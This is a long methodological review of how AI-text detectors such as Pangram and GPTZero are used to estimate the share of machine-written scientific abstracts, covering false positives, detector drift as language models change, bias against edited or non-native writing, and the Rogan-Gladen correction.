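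| Year | GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | Pangram: "AI" | Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 9.0 | 24.0 | 7.4 | 27.5 |
| 2024 | 21.9 | 45.4 | 17.8 | 40.7 |
| 2025 | 29.4 | 53.7 | 23.2 | 34.5 |

Counting "mixed" essays raised Pangram's false positive rate in 2022 from 0.1% to 2.8% and its estimate for 2023 from 7.4% to 27.5%. False positives at the 2022 rate would account for less than 3 of those 20 additional points, so most of the "mixed" essays from 2023 probably contain some AI writing. Leaving the label out gives a cleaner count of mostly AI-written essays but misses most of the partial use. Elazar and Antoniak, who counted Pangram's "Possibly AI" label in their study of arXiv abstracts, accepted more false flags to miss fewer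 cases.

The chance of at least one error also rises with the number of texts tested per person or paper. In 2022, Pangram labeled only 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed", but 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay with such a label. If the errors were independent, the rate for applicants with five essays would be 1 − 0.972⁵, or 13%. The same problem would arise if an analyst tested every section of a paper and counted the paper if any section was flagged.

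Abstracts may get "mixed" labels less often than essays do. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 old abstracts through Pangram, and it labeled none of them "AI-assisted". They used a later version of Pangram than Isley and colleagues did, so either the update or the kind of text could explain the difference.

### Old abstracts as a stand-in for new ones

A threshold set on old abstracts keeps its false positive rate only if people still write the way they did then. Nobody can test this on recent abstracts, so researchers can only check whether the rate was stable in the years before ChatGPT.

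The false positive rate seems to have stayed below its target on arXiv papers. Huang and colleagues set a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.01% on passages from 2018 to 2020, then applied it to passages from 2018, 2019 and 2021. The detector flagged 0.008% of the proofs and 0.003% of the prose. However, the test covers only one year after the calibration period, and a count of abstracts from 2026 would need the threshold to hold for six.

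The admissions essays are less reassuring. The share that Pangram labeled "AI" or "mixed" doubled from 1.4% in 2020 to 2.8% in 2022, and with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.3 points, chance is an unlikely explanation. Applicants may have begun using stronger grammar tools or early AI writing aids, or the applicant pool may have changed. Whatever the cause, an analyst who relied on the 2020 rate would have underestimated the 2022 rate by half.

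Language models used as detectors may also flag newer human text more often. When Desai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it flagged one of the 9,687 human documents, but 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram classified as human. The researchers note that Gemini may have correctly flagged some AI-generated articles that Pangram missed.

Suppose the false positive rate drifts from 1% to 3% without the analyst noticing. In a corpus of 1,000 abstracts, 900 of them human, the detector would wrongly flag 27 human abstracts instead of 9, which would raise the flagged fraction by 1.8 points. Drift of that size could create a small false rise or a small false difference between two years. It could not produce the jump that Karr and colleagues observed, from none of 306 abstracts in 2013–2015 to 14.9% of 336 abstracts in 2023–2025. Drift alone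 could explain that jump only if human writing had changed so much that Pangram now wrongly flagged about one in seven human abstracts.

The kind of text may be a bigger problem for a threshold than the text's age. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh writing, found that a detector can still rank new texts well when its threshold no longer suits them. At the default threshold of 0.5, a trained detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages in the test set and 10.3% of human text from the web.

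### Whether the detector has seen the old abstracts before

A detector may also have a clean record on old abstracts because it trained on them. Pangram's early training pool, for instance, included 3 million old scientific papers. If the test abstracts were in that pool, the detector may have learned that those particular texts are human. If a detector had trained on the 2019 abstracts, passed everything it trained on, and wrongly flagged 10% of all other human writing, it would flag none of the abstracts from 2019 and 10% of those from 2026, even if no author had ever used a language model.

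Huang and colleagues accept that any trained detector may have seen its test papers in training, including their own, which is built on a large language model that has probably read them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* excludes from its calibration any benchmark that overlaps a detector's training data, but this works only where the overlap is known. Pangram does not publish its training set, so it may have trained on some of the 5,000 journal abstracts, of which it wrongly flagged only one.

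The admissions essays are the best evidence that the detectors' low false positive rates don't depend on memory of their training texts. Applicants sent the essays privately to one university, so it is very unlikely that Pangram or GPTZero had trained on them. Yet both detectors labeled almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". These are essays, however, and an equally good test for abstracts would need old ones that never appeared online.

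Desai and colleagues looked for memorisation in two other ways, mostly with language models prompted to act as detectors. First, they tested 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Second, they checked whether the models relied on dates. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before language models existed. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mentioned dates. None of the three strongest models changed more than four verdicts, no more than between two runs of the same prompt. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, switched from human to AI in 29 of its verdicts on who had come up with the ideas.

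The timing of the increase also makes memorisation a poor explanation for most of the growth in flags. If a detector only remembered its training texts, its flags would jump where the training data ended and then stay flat. Isley and colleagues used one version of Pangram throughout, and the share of essays it labelled "AI" rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 7.4%, 17.8% and 23.2% in the next three years. Memorisation may still make a published false positive rate somewhat too low.

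### Non-native and edited writing

The best-known evidence that detectors treat some writers unfairly is a 2023 study of seven detectors. Researchers tested them on essays Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on the American ones (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025).

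The explanation was perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text's words are. People with a smaller vocabulary choose more common, predictable words, and the TOEFL essays that all the detectors misclassified had lower perplexity than the rest. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When it simplified the word choices in the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. They flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT rewrote them with richer word choices, which means that editing by a language model could make a text look more human.

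Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, replied that its own detector showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, its recommended minimum. Most abstracts are shorter than that, so the reply does not address the concern for them. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's reply and adds that there is anecdotal evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers.

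The detectors of 2023 are now out of date, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flag international applicants, or those who took an English test, more often than others. False flags were so rare in their data that they could have missed a moderate difference, but a gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious.

Comparing groups of writers has a weakness, because the groups also differ in subject, education and purpose. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing each document with itself. They used 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, a Korean editing company where one of them works, between 2018 and 2025. A native speaker had edited each one, and company rules allowed the editors to use AI only to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation. About half of the documents were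 academic manuscripts and more than a third were for admissions. The median length was 950 words. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions, and for the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 they counted every flag as false:

| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank (how predictable each word is) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 92.7% | 94.4% |
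| RADAR (trained classifier) | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ (uses word probabilities) | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same edits made MAGE flag fewer than half as many documents as before and made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more. Heavier editing moved the scores further in the same direction. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 for the most edited fifth. Human editing alone can therefore move a text towards or away from the threshold, depending on the detector.

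The percentages in the table are less informative than they look because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, without calibrating any threshold on human text. Log-rank flagged every original manuscript, so its threshold was too low. If they had set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the originals' scores, every detector would have flagged 1% of the originals, and the useful number would have been the percentage of edited versions above the same threshold. The change in flags between the two versions also depends on the threshold, although they argue that it does not. Log-rank could not flag more manuscripts after editing because it had already flagged them all. The changes in the average score are safer evidence, though they reached the usual level of practical importance in only 7 of the 13 detectors.

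RoBERTa's rate on unedited manuscripts rose from 92.7% for the earlier ones to 96.4% for those from 2023 to 2025, while MAGE's fell from 21.9% to 10.1%. Human editing moves the two detectors' rates in those same directions, so a likely cause is that many customers had already polished their drafts with ChatGPT. A shift in the kinds of documents customers sent could also explain these changes.

The study tested no commercial detectors, so it cannot show whether Pangram, the detector behind most recent counts of arXiv abstracts, treats edited abstracts differently. Running commercial detectors on private manuscripts from before 2022 would also have been a good test of memorisation. Some fields could be at greater risk of false positives. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites research that found false positives especially common in literature reviews, perhaps because their formal,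 formulaic style resembles AI writing.

### Comparing fields and countries

If a detector wrongly flags one group's human abstracts more often than another's, comparing the flagged fractions can show a difference in AI use that does not exist. Suppose that 10% of abstracts are machine-written in each of two countries, and that a detector catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the human abstracts from the first country and 5% from the second, it flags 9.9% of all abstracts from the first and 13.5% from the second, so the second country appears to use AI about a third more.

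A false positive rate for the whole corpus can hide such a gap. Cui and colleagues tested detectors on 7,521 human-written documents from eight categories, including scientific abstracts, recipes and poems. One detector, Telescope, wrongly flagged 11 documents, or 0.15%. In its worst category, the upper limit on its false positive rate was 1.31%, which corresponds to seven false flags among 1,000 documents, more than half of its errors. Cui and colleagues therefore require a detector's upper limit to stay at or below 1% in every category.

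Among abstracts published between 2023 and 2025 in the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. GPTZero's figures were lower but followed the same general pattern. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, but the difference could partly reflect how people write in each field. Detectors gave higher scores to abstracts with many long and academic words, and lower scores to those with many numbers and symbols.

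Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015, so by the 3/*n* rule its false positive rate in theology was then at most about 4%. Unless theologians have since changed their style, false flags can account for only a small part of the 26.6%. The gap between theology and chemistry may still exaggerate the difference in AI use, because Pangram also detected more of the rewritten abstracts in theology (92%) than in chemistry (74%).

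The safest approach is to measure each group's false positive rate on texts it wrote before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues did this for domestic and international applicants. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 38.6% of domestic and 69.3% of international applicants in 2025, but almost none from either group before ChatGPT, so false flags are very unlikely to explain the gap. The rate is harder to measure for small groups. If a country has only 100 old abstracts on arXiv and the detector flags none of them, the false positive rate there could still be 3%, enough to reverse the order of two countries whose flagged fractions differ by two points.

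## Machine-written abstracts that detectors miss as models change

Analysts can measure a detector's false positive rate on abstracts from before ChatGPT, but there is no similar fixed benchmark for its detection rate, which depends on which language model wrote the text. Authors keep moving to newer models, whose style may differ from anything in the detector's training data.

Model turnover seems to be speeding up. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them. Use of models released in 2019 peaked 4.0 years after release, compared with 1.5 years for models released in 2023. Part of this shortening could arise because the data end in 2025, too early to show a 2023 model peaking after three years. But the trend held when Trišović set a minimum age for the models. The study covers models used as research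 tools, for example to classify documents, but not as writing aids. Authors who write in a chat window may switch even faster, because the company often changes the default model.

### Detectors trained only on earlier models

Nakajima and Mizuno studied how model turnover affects detection. They used 23 versions released between June 2023 and August 2026, with 14 from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba. Every detector in the main experiments is the same RoBERTa network, trained on the same papers and set to flag 1% of human abstracts, so the detectors differ only in which versions produced the rewrites.

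They compared four ways of maintaining a detector:

| The detector trains on rewrites by | Situation this imitates | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| The version it judges | Full access to the new model | Median 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones from the same company | Retraining as soon as a model appears | Median 99.3% |
| Only the company's earlier versions | New text arrives before any training examples | Median 95.4% for 18 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
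| Only the company's oldest version in the study | A detector that nobody updates | At most 0.6% for OpenAI's versions from GPT-5 on; 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

The third row is closest to the situation of someone estimating the share of AI-generated abstracts among recent preprints. The worst case in that row is Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026.

Detection held up across some new models, then collapsed in a single step. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models still caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4, which has a different architecture, and those trained on Qwen2.5 caught 94.7% of the rewrites by Qwen3. After the collapse, detection recovered quickly. Once GPT-5 was in the training set, the detector caught 85.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1. The time since a detector's last update is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works.

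Detection also drops with a simpler detector or a looser threshold. A detector that only counts words, trained on past versions, caught 4.4% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 1.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. When Nakajima and Mizuno loosened the threshold to allow 5% false flags, the RoBERTa detectors still caught just 57.9% and 14.0%.

Older results can look more reassuring because they cover smaller changes in the models. *M4* (2023), a collection of test texts for detectors, includes answers that ChatGPT gave to Reddit questions in March and September 2023. A detector trained on the March answers still worked on the September ones, but both sets came from the same early period of ChatGPT. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested classifiers on 2,038 texts from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released after both of the study's training collections. The classifiers' miss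 rates were inconsistent, and the study concludes that each classifier had learned patterns specific to its own training collection.

### Detectors that miss older models

A detector can fail on models older or newer than the one it was trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each of 23 model versions and ran every detector on the rewrites by all 23. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, and the detectors trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4.

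Detectors failed on earlier versions of a company's models almost as often as on later ones. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites in 41. Detectors often did better on models from other companies than on other generations from the same company. The detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model from about the same time.

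Detectors trained on newer models can fail on text from older ones, which matters for any study that covers several years. An analyst who trains a detector on 2026 models may miss most of the AI writing in abstracts from 2023, and will then overestimate how much AI use has grown since.

### Vocabulary distance between models

If two models favor the same words, a detector trained on one should recognise the other. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how far apart two models' vocabularies are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They pooled all the rewrites by each version and calculated the relative frequency of every word. Call the two lists of frequencies *P* and *Q*, and their average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2. The divergence is

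JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over all the words. It is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

Suppose two models use only two words. One uses them 60% and 40% of the time, and the other 40% and 60%. The average is 50% for each word, and the divergence is 0.03. If the splits were 90/10 and 10/90, the divergence would be 0.53.

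For each of the 253 pairs among the 23 versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the divergence with the detection rate averaged over both directions. Detection rates tended to be lower for pairs with greater divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.85 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed ranking). None of 10,000 random shuffles of the version labels gave a correlation as strong. Release dates might have explained the link, since models released close together also tend to have similar vocabularies, but allowing for the time between releases only reduced the correlation to −0.79. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that detectors trained on past versions missed most, were also the farthest in vocabulary from all of their company's earlier models.

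Vocabulary distance could give early warning of these failures, because anyone can calculate it from a sample of a new model's rewrites without training a detector. The correlation does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures. Users of a commercial detector would also need to know which models' text it was trained on, and companies seldom publish that.

The vocabulary of real abstracts is changing too. Geng and colleagues found that the frequency of "together" in arXiv abstracts fell markedly after ChatGPT's release and then rose rapidly. They think this reflects opposite preferences in older and newer models, which would mean that many authors switched to newer models. Newer models also use words such as "delve" less often.

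### Public detectors used as released

Researchers without the means to train a detector can download one. Nakajima and Mizuno ran four such detectors on the same rewrites, without any training on scientific abstracts, after setting each threshold to flag 1% of human ones:

| Detector | Median caught, 23 versions | Most caught, any version | Median area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.55 |
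| RADAR | 0.5% | 17.0% | 0.60 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 4.3% | 20.2% | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 2.5% | 30.3% | 0.67 |

At this threshold, a detector that flagged abstracts at random would catch 1% of the rewrites. Two of the four detectors caught less than that for a typical version, so they flagged human abstracts at a higher rate than machine-written ones.

The strict threshold explains only part of the failure. None of the four median areas is far above 0.5, the value for a detector that ranks texts no better than chance. In some cases, though, a detector ranks texts well but misses many machine-written ones because of the threshold. RADAR, for example, had an area of 0.898 on the rewrites by Llama 4 but caught only 17.0% of them.

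*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) trained a separate detector for each of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and found that the detectors often transferred well between models. This result is hard to apply to a count of abstracts because the study measured transfer by the area under the curve, which can stay high while the detection rate at a low false positive rate falls sharply.

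### Covering every version at once

An analyst might collect rewrites from every version and try to detect them all. When Nakajima and Mizuno flagged every abstract that any of their 23 detectors flagged, they caught 98.6% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites and a higher share of every other version's, but the false positive rate was 11.9%. If the detectors' errors were independent, the rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%. It was lower because some human abstracts were flagged by several detectors.

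They also trained one pooled detector on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 versions. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A third approach keeps the 23 detectors and gives them a joint threshold. It converts each detector's score for an abstract to a percentile among that detector's scores for human abstracts, then uses the highest of the 23 percentiles as the abstract's score. The threshold is set so that 1% of human abstracts reach it.

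| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Median caught, 23 versions | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 11.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| 23 detectors, joint threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

The joint threshold seems the best of the three for counting AI-generated abstracts, but it requires a new detector for every new model. Separate thresholds also distort trends over time. As Nakajima and Mizuno added detectors in order of release, the share of human abstracts flagged rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with 23. If an analyst judged each month's abstracts with the detectors available at the time, the flagged share would rise by about ten points even if no author used AI.

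The pooled detector may have missed so much because it was trained on few examples of each model. Its 3,164 rewrites came from 23 versions, so only about 140 were by Muse-Glimmer. But when Nakajima and Mizuno trained it on all the available rewrites, more than 72,000, it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's on average. The miss rate also became erratic, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how they split the papers. A larger network might perform better. The 27-billion-parameter detector of Huang and colleagues did well after training on 15 models at once, although it classified passages from full papers and had far more training data.

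Another remedy, described in *Hitting a Moving Target*, needs no labeled examples of the new model's text. The detector trains on known human text together with the unlabeled batch of texts it has to judge. It learns to classify the known human texts as human and as much of the batch as possible as machine-written. Abstracts in the batch that resemble the known human texts are still classified as human, while those that share an unfamiliar style are classified as machine-written. In tests on single sentences from arXiv abstracts, a conventional detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the text by another model, gpt-oss-120b. Detectors trained with the unlabeled batch did about as well as conventional ones trained on the model that wrote the text, or better.

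The method assumes that recent human writing resembles the known human examples. If scientists' own style has changed since 2021, the detector may mistake the change for AI use. A variant that starts from known machine text is less affected by such drift, but it is worse at detecting machine text.

### Commercial detectors and new models

Pangram's maker updates the detector's training set as new models appear. Nakajima and Mizuno tested version 3.3.2 on each of the 23 model versions' rewrites of 400 papers' abstracts. Pangram had wrongly flagged one of their 5,000 human abstracts. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human. Even by this lenient standard, the share missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

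GPT-5 was one of the two versions that Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors failed on, yet it was the easiest for Pangram to detect. Pangram had probably trained on GPT-5 text before releasing version 3.3.2 in May 2026, three months before Muse-Glimmer came out. Overall, though, release dates explain little, since their rank correlation with the share of abstracts missed was 0.25, within the range of chance.

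Counts of AI-generated abstracts can be too low in the period between a model's release and a detector's update. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, and according to *Hitting a Moving Target*, Pangram flagged 34% of the abstracts it wrote until an update in May raised the rate. Pangram's maker reported at the time that the detector caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. The two tests used different prompts and texts, which may explain the gap. An analyst who relied on the company's figure would have had no reason to suspect that the detection rate might be much lower.

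Detection rates fell again with later models. Huang and colleagues generated 100 prose passages each with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released while they were preparing their paper. When Pangram 4 read text extracted from PDFs, it labeled about 21% of each model's passages as AI or mixed, compared with 69% for the five advanced models they had tested before. The team's own text detector caught 41% of the GPT-6 Astra passages and 42% of the Claude Opus 5.5 passages. After they added 1,150 proofs and prose passages by the two models, about 1.5% of its training data, the rates rose to 55% and 47%. With so few passages, the increase for Claude Opus 5.5 could be due to chance.

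A general-purpose model prompted to detect AI text needs no training examples from a particular model version. Prompted models from before 2026 did badly, as Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues found with GPT-4.1. But Desai and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Prompted models were weaker on text that a model had written or reworded from a person's ideas, which includes rewritten abstracts. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised 81% of it. Some of that text was only very lightly edited, so the rate for full rewrites may be higher. Nakajima and Mizuno did not test prompted models, so it is unclear whether they would have avoided the collapses.

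Pangram's miss rate also varied by subject. Across all 23 versions, it missed 45.2% of the rewritten health abstracts but only 26.5% of those from the social sciences, with the life sciences (33.4%) and the physical sciences (31.4%) in between. If authors in every field had a model rewrite 20% of their abstracts, Pangram would flag 11.0% in the health sciences and 14.7% in the social sciences, so health researchers would appear to use AI a quarter less than social scientists. The health figure rests on only 40 papers, each rewritten 23 times, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

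### How far the results apply to preprints

All of Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts come from one English-language journal with professional editing, and preprints are more varied. Their 23 versions come from three companies, none of them Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek. Nobody knows how many scientists write with Muse-Glimmer, so the 3.8% result may matter little for a real count. The result for GPT-5 probably matters more, because ChatGPT's users moved to it in August 2025.

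The main experiment used only one rewriting method, which went through bullet points. As a check, the models also rewrote 500 abstracts using two simpler prompts, one asking for academic language and the other for better clarity and coherence. Detectors trained on earlier model versions caught 5.8% and 7.9% of the GPT-5 rewrites, respectively, so detection still collapsed when the model changed. Detectors trained on the right version also did worse, with a median detection rate of 88.1% for academic language and 75.9% for clarity, compared with 97.3% for the bullet-point method on the same number of abstracts. The near-perfect rates in the main experiment are therefore probably too high for authors who just ask a model to improve their draft. Rates would be lower still for lightly edited text or for machine-written text that authors deliberately disguise.

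### A fall in flags without a fall in use

When a detector misses a new model, it distorts the estimated trend as well as the total. Suppose 1,000 abstracts appear each month and a model has rewritten 400 of them. The detector catches 99% of the old model's rewrites and 4% of the new model's, close to the rates on either side of the Muse-Glimmer boundary, and wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts.

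| | Rewritten by old model | Rewritten by new model | Human-written | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 400 | 0 | 600 | 40.2% |
| Half the users switch | 200 | 200 | 600 | 21.2% |
| Nobody switches, and 200 more authors start with the new model | 400 | 200 | 400 | 40.8% |

In the second row, the flagged share halves although authors use AI as much as before. In the third, AI use rises from 40% to 60% but the flagged share barely changes. If the company then retrained the detector to catch 99% of the new model's text, the flagged share in the second row would return to 40.2%, and the monthly figures would show a sudden drop and recovery in AI use that never happened. Correcting for error rates would not help unless someone had measured how often the detector catches the new model's text.

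Backward failure distorts the trend the other way, by exaggerating growth. Suppose that GPT-4 rewrote 20% of abstracts in 2023 and newer models rewrote 40% in 2026. A detector trained only on the newer models, which catches 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, would flag 0.8% of the 2023 abstracts and 40.2% of those from 2026. The flagged share would grow fiftyfold even though use had only doubled.

Monthly arXiv figures from Huang and colleagues may show a detector missing more machine-written text as models change. The figures cover prose passages from papers with mathematical proofs. In computer science, the detector flagged 47.6% of passages in May 2026, 46.0% in June, 41.2% in July and 40.8% in August. Each month's sample had at least 1,291 papers. The fall from May to August is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues do not explain it.

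Model turnover could explain the fall in the flagged share in computer science. The detector had caught about 91% of prose by the advanced models it trained on, at a threshold slightly stricter than the one for the arXiv count, but less than half of the prose by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It had not trained on GPT-5.6 either, which OpenAI released that summer. But the flagged share in mathematics rose over the same months, from 20.3% to 23.1%. If mathematicians were also switching models, new AI users must have outweighed the loss in detection. Computer scientists may also have used AI less, or a different mix of authors may have posted papers over the summer. Running a detector trained on the newer models over the same passages would help show whether turnover caused the fall. If it did, the August figure should rise more than the May one.

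## Turning a count of flagged abstracts into a corrected share

The simplest way to estimate the share of machine-written papers is to run a detector over a corpus and report the fraction it flags. Early studies of arXiv papers used this method, and many recent ones still do, partly because correcting the fraction requires two error rates that are hard to measure.

### The flagged fraction as an estimate

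*Quantitative Analysis of AI-Generated Texts in Academic Research* (Akram, 2024) ran the commercial detector Originality.ai on 13,000 arXiv papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. The share it flagged rose from 3.61% to 6.22% in the year after ChatGPT's release. In computer science, the share was 3.17% in 2019, 4.38% just before the release and 7.37% at the end of 2023. Akram presents the whole series, including the 2019 figure, as a record of AI use.

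Hardly any scientist wrote with a language model in 2019, so nearly all of the 3.17% flagged that year must be false flags. Gray's earlier paper, *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024), describes Akram's result as a rise from a baseline of about 3% to more than 7%. Subtracting the 2019 share leaves 4.2 points for late 2023, while subtracting the 4.38% flagged just before ChatGPT's release leaves 3.0. The increase between 2019 and 2022 could have come from early writing tools built on GPT-3 or from a change in the papers themselves, and the flags do not show which.

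Subtraction also doesn't account for the machine-written papers that the detector missed. Akram cites detection rates of 94–96%, but those are for text generated by GPT-3 and two other early models, not for papers that authors polished with ChatGPT.

The flagged fraction is right only when false flags and misses cancel out. For a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts and misses 20% of machine-written ones, they cancel out when the true share is 4.8%. The flagged fraction is too high when the true share is below 4.8% and too low when it is above. If half of the abstracts are machine-written, for example, the detector flags only 40.5% of all abstracts. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive medical tests is likewise a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

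### Deriving the correction

The calculation on the invented corpus of 1,000 abstracts works for any corpus. Call the flagged fraction *f*, the true share *s*, the false positive rate *a* and the false negative rate *b*. The correct flags and the false ones then add up to

*f* = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Collecting the terms that contain *s* gives

*f* = *a* + *s*(1 − *a* − *b*)

and solving for *s* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

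*s* = (*f* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The numerator removes the flags that would appear if humans had written every abstract. The denominator, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, is the average number of flags added when a machine-written abstract replaces a human one.

Suppose a detector flags 25% of a corpus and has a false positive rate of 1%. The corrected share then depends almost entirely on how much the detector misses:

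| Machine-written abstracts missed | Calculation | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 / 0.99 | 24% |
| 20% | 0.24 / 0.79 | 30% |
| 60% | 0.24 / 0.39 | 62% |
| 80% | 0.24 / 0.19 | 126% |

The last row is impossible, because a detector that misses 80% of machine-written abstracts would flag only 20% of a corpus written entirely by machines, not 25%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating how common a disease is, gives the general rule that the expected fraction of positive tests must lie between the false positive rate and the detection rate. A corrected share above 100% or below zero therefore means that at least one of the error rates is wrong for the corpus, unless the sample was small enough for chance to explain it. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues advise researchers who try a range of error rates to exclude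 any combination that could not have produced the observed fraction.

Under the rule, a flagged fraction of 25% means that the detector catches at least 25% of the machine-written abstracts in that corpus, whatever its test results were. The analyst can't tell from that fraction whether the detector catches 30% of them or 95%.

The correction fails when a detector flags human and machine-written abstracts at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero and the flags contain no information about the share. Detectors with nearly equal rates are almost as useless, because a small change in the flagged fraction produces a large change in the estimated share. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, Binoculars typically caught 2.5% of rewritten abstracts at a threshold that flagged 1% of human ones, so the denominator would be 0.015. A flagged fraction of 1.2% would give a share of 13%, and 1.5%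 would give 33%.

### Which error matters more

The false positive rate matters most when few abstracts are machine-written, and the false negative rate when many are. *When Bayes goes bad* shows this with simulated tests, and the formula gives the same result for a corpus from early 2023, with 2% flagged, and a later one with 25% flagged:

| False positive rate | Missed | Corrected share if 2% flagged | Corrected share if 25% flagged |
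|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 20% | 1.3% | 30% |
| 2% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| 1% | 60% | 2.6% | 62% |

In the early corpus, a one-point error in the false positive rate could reduce the estimated share to zero or double it. In the later corpus, the same error changes the estimate by about one point. Analysts can measure the false positive rate well on old abstracts, but it is the error rate that matters least for current counts.

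In the most recent arXiv figures, Huang and colleagues report that their detector flagged 17.6% of the proofs in papers from August 2026, at a threshold that wrongly flags about 0.01% of human passages. False flags can have added only about 0.01 percentage points, so 17.6% is in effect a lower limit. The corrected share is very nearly 17.6% divided by the detection rate, or about 20% if the detector caught 90% of the machine-written proofs and about 35% if it caught half.

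### Test results and the real corpus

The correction assumes that the error rates from the tests also hold in the corpus. Edwards and colleagues call the lack of suitable error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the method in epidemiology. For abstracts, the miss rate is harder to obtain than the false-positive rate, because it depends on which language models the authors used.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how a detector performs on real use. It reports that the detector flagged 11.2% of publications in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* as of March 2025, compared with 0% to 2.2% in the months before generative tools became popular. Among papers whose authors disclosed using a language model, the detector flagged only 40%. Assuming a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 40%, the corrected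 share is 26%, more than twice the published figure.

But the 26% figure measures something different from the 11.2% figure. An author who discloses AI use may have asked a model only to fix the grammar, and the detector may be right not to flag that paper. If so, the correction estimates the share of papers with any AI use that an author would disclose, not the share with machine-written prose. Only a few papers carried a disclosure, and their authors may have used AI differently from authors who used it without disclosing it.

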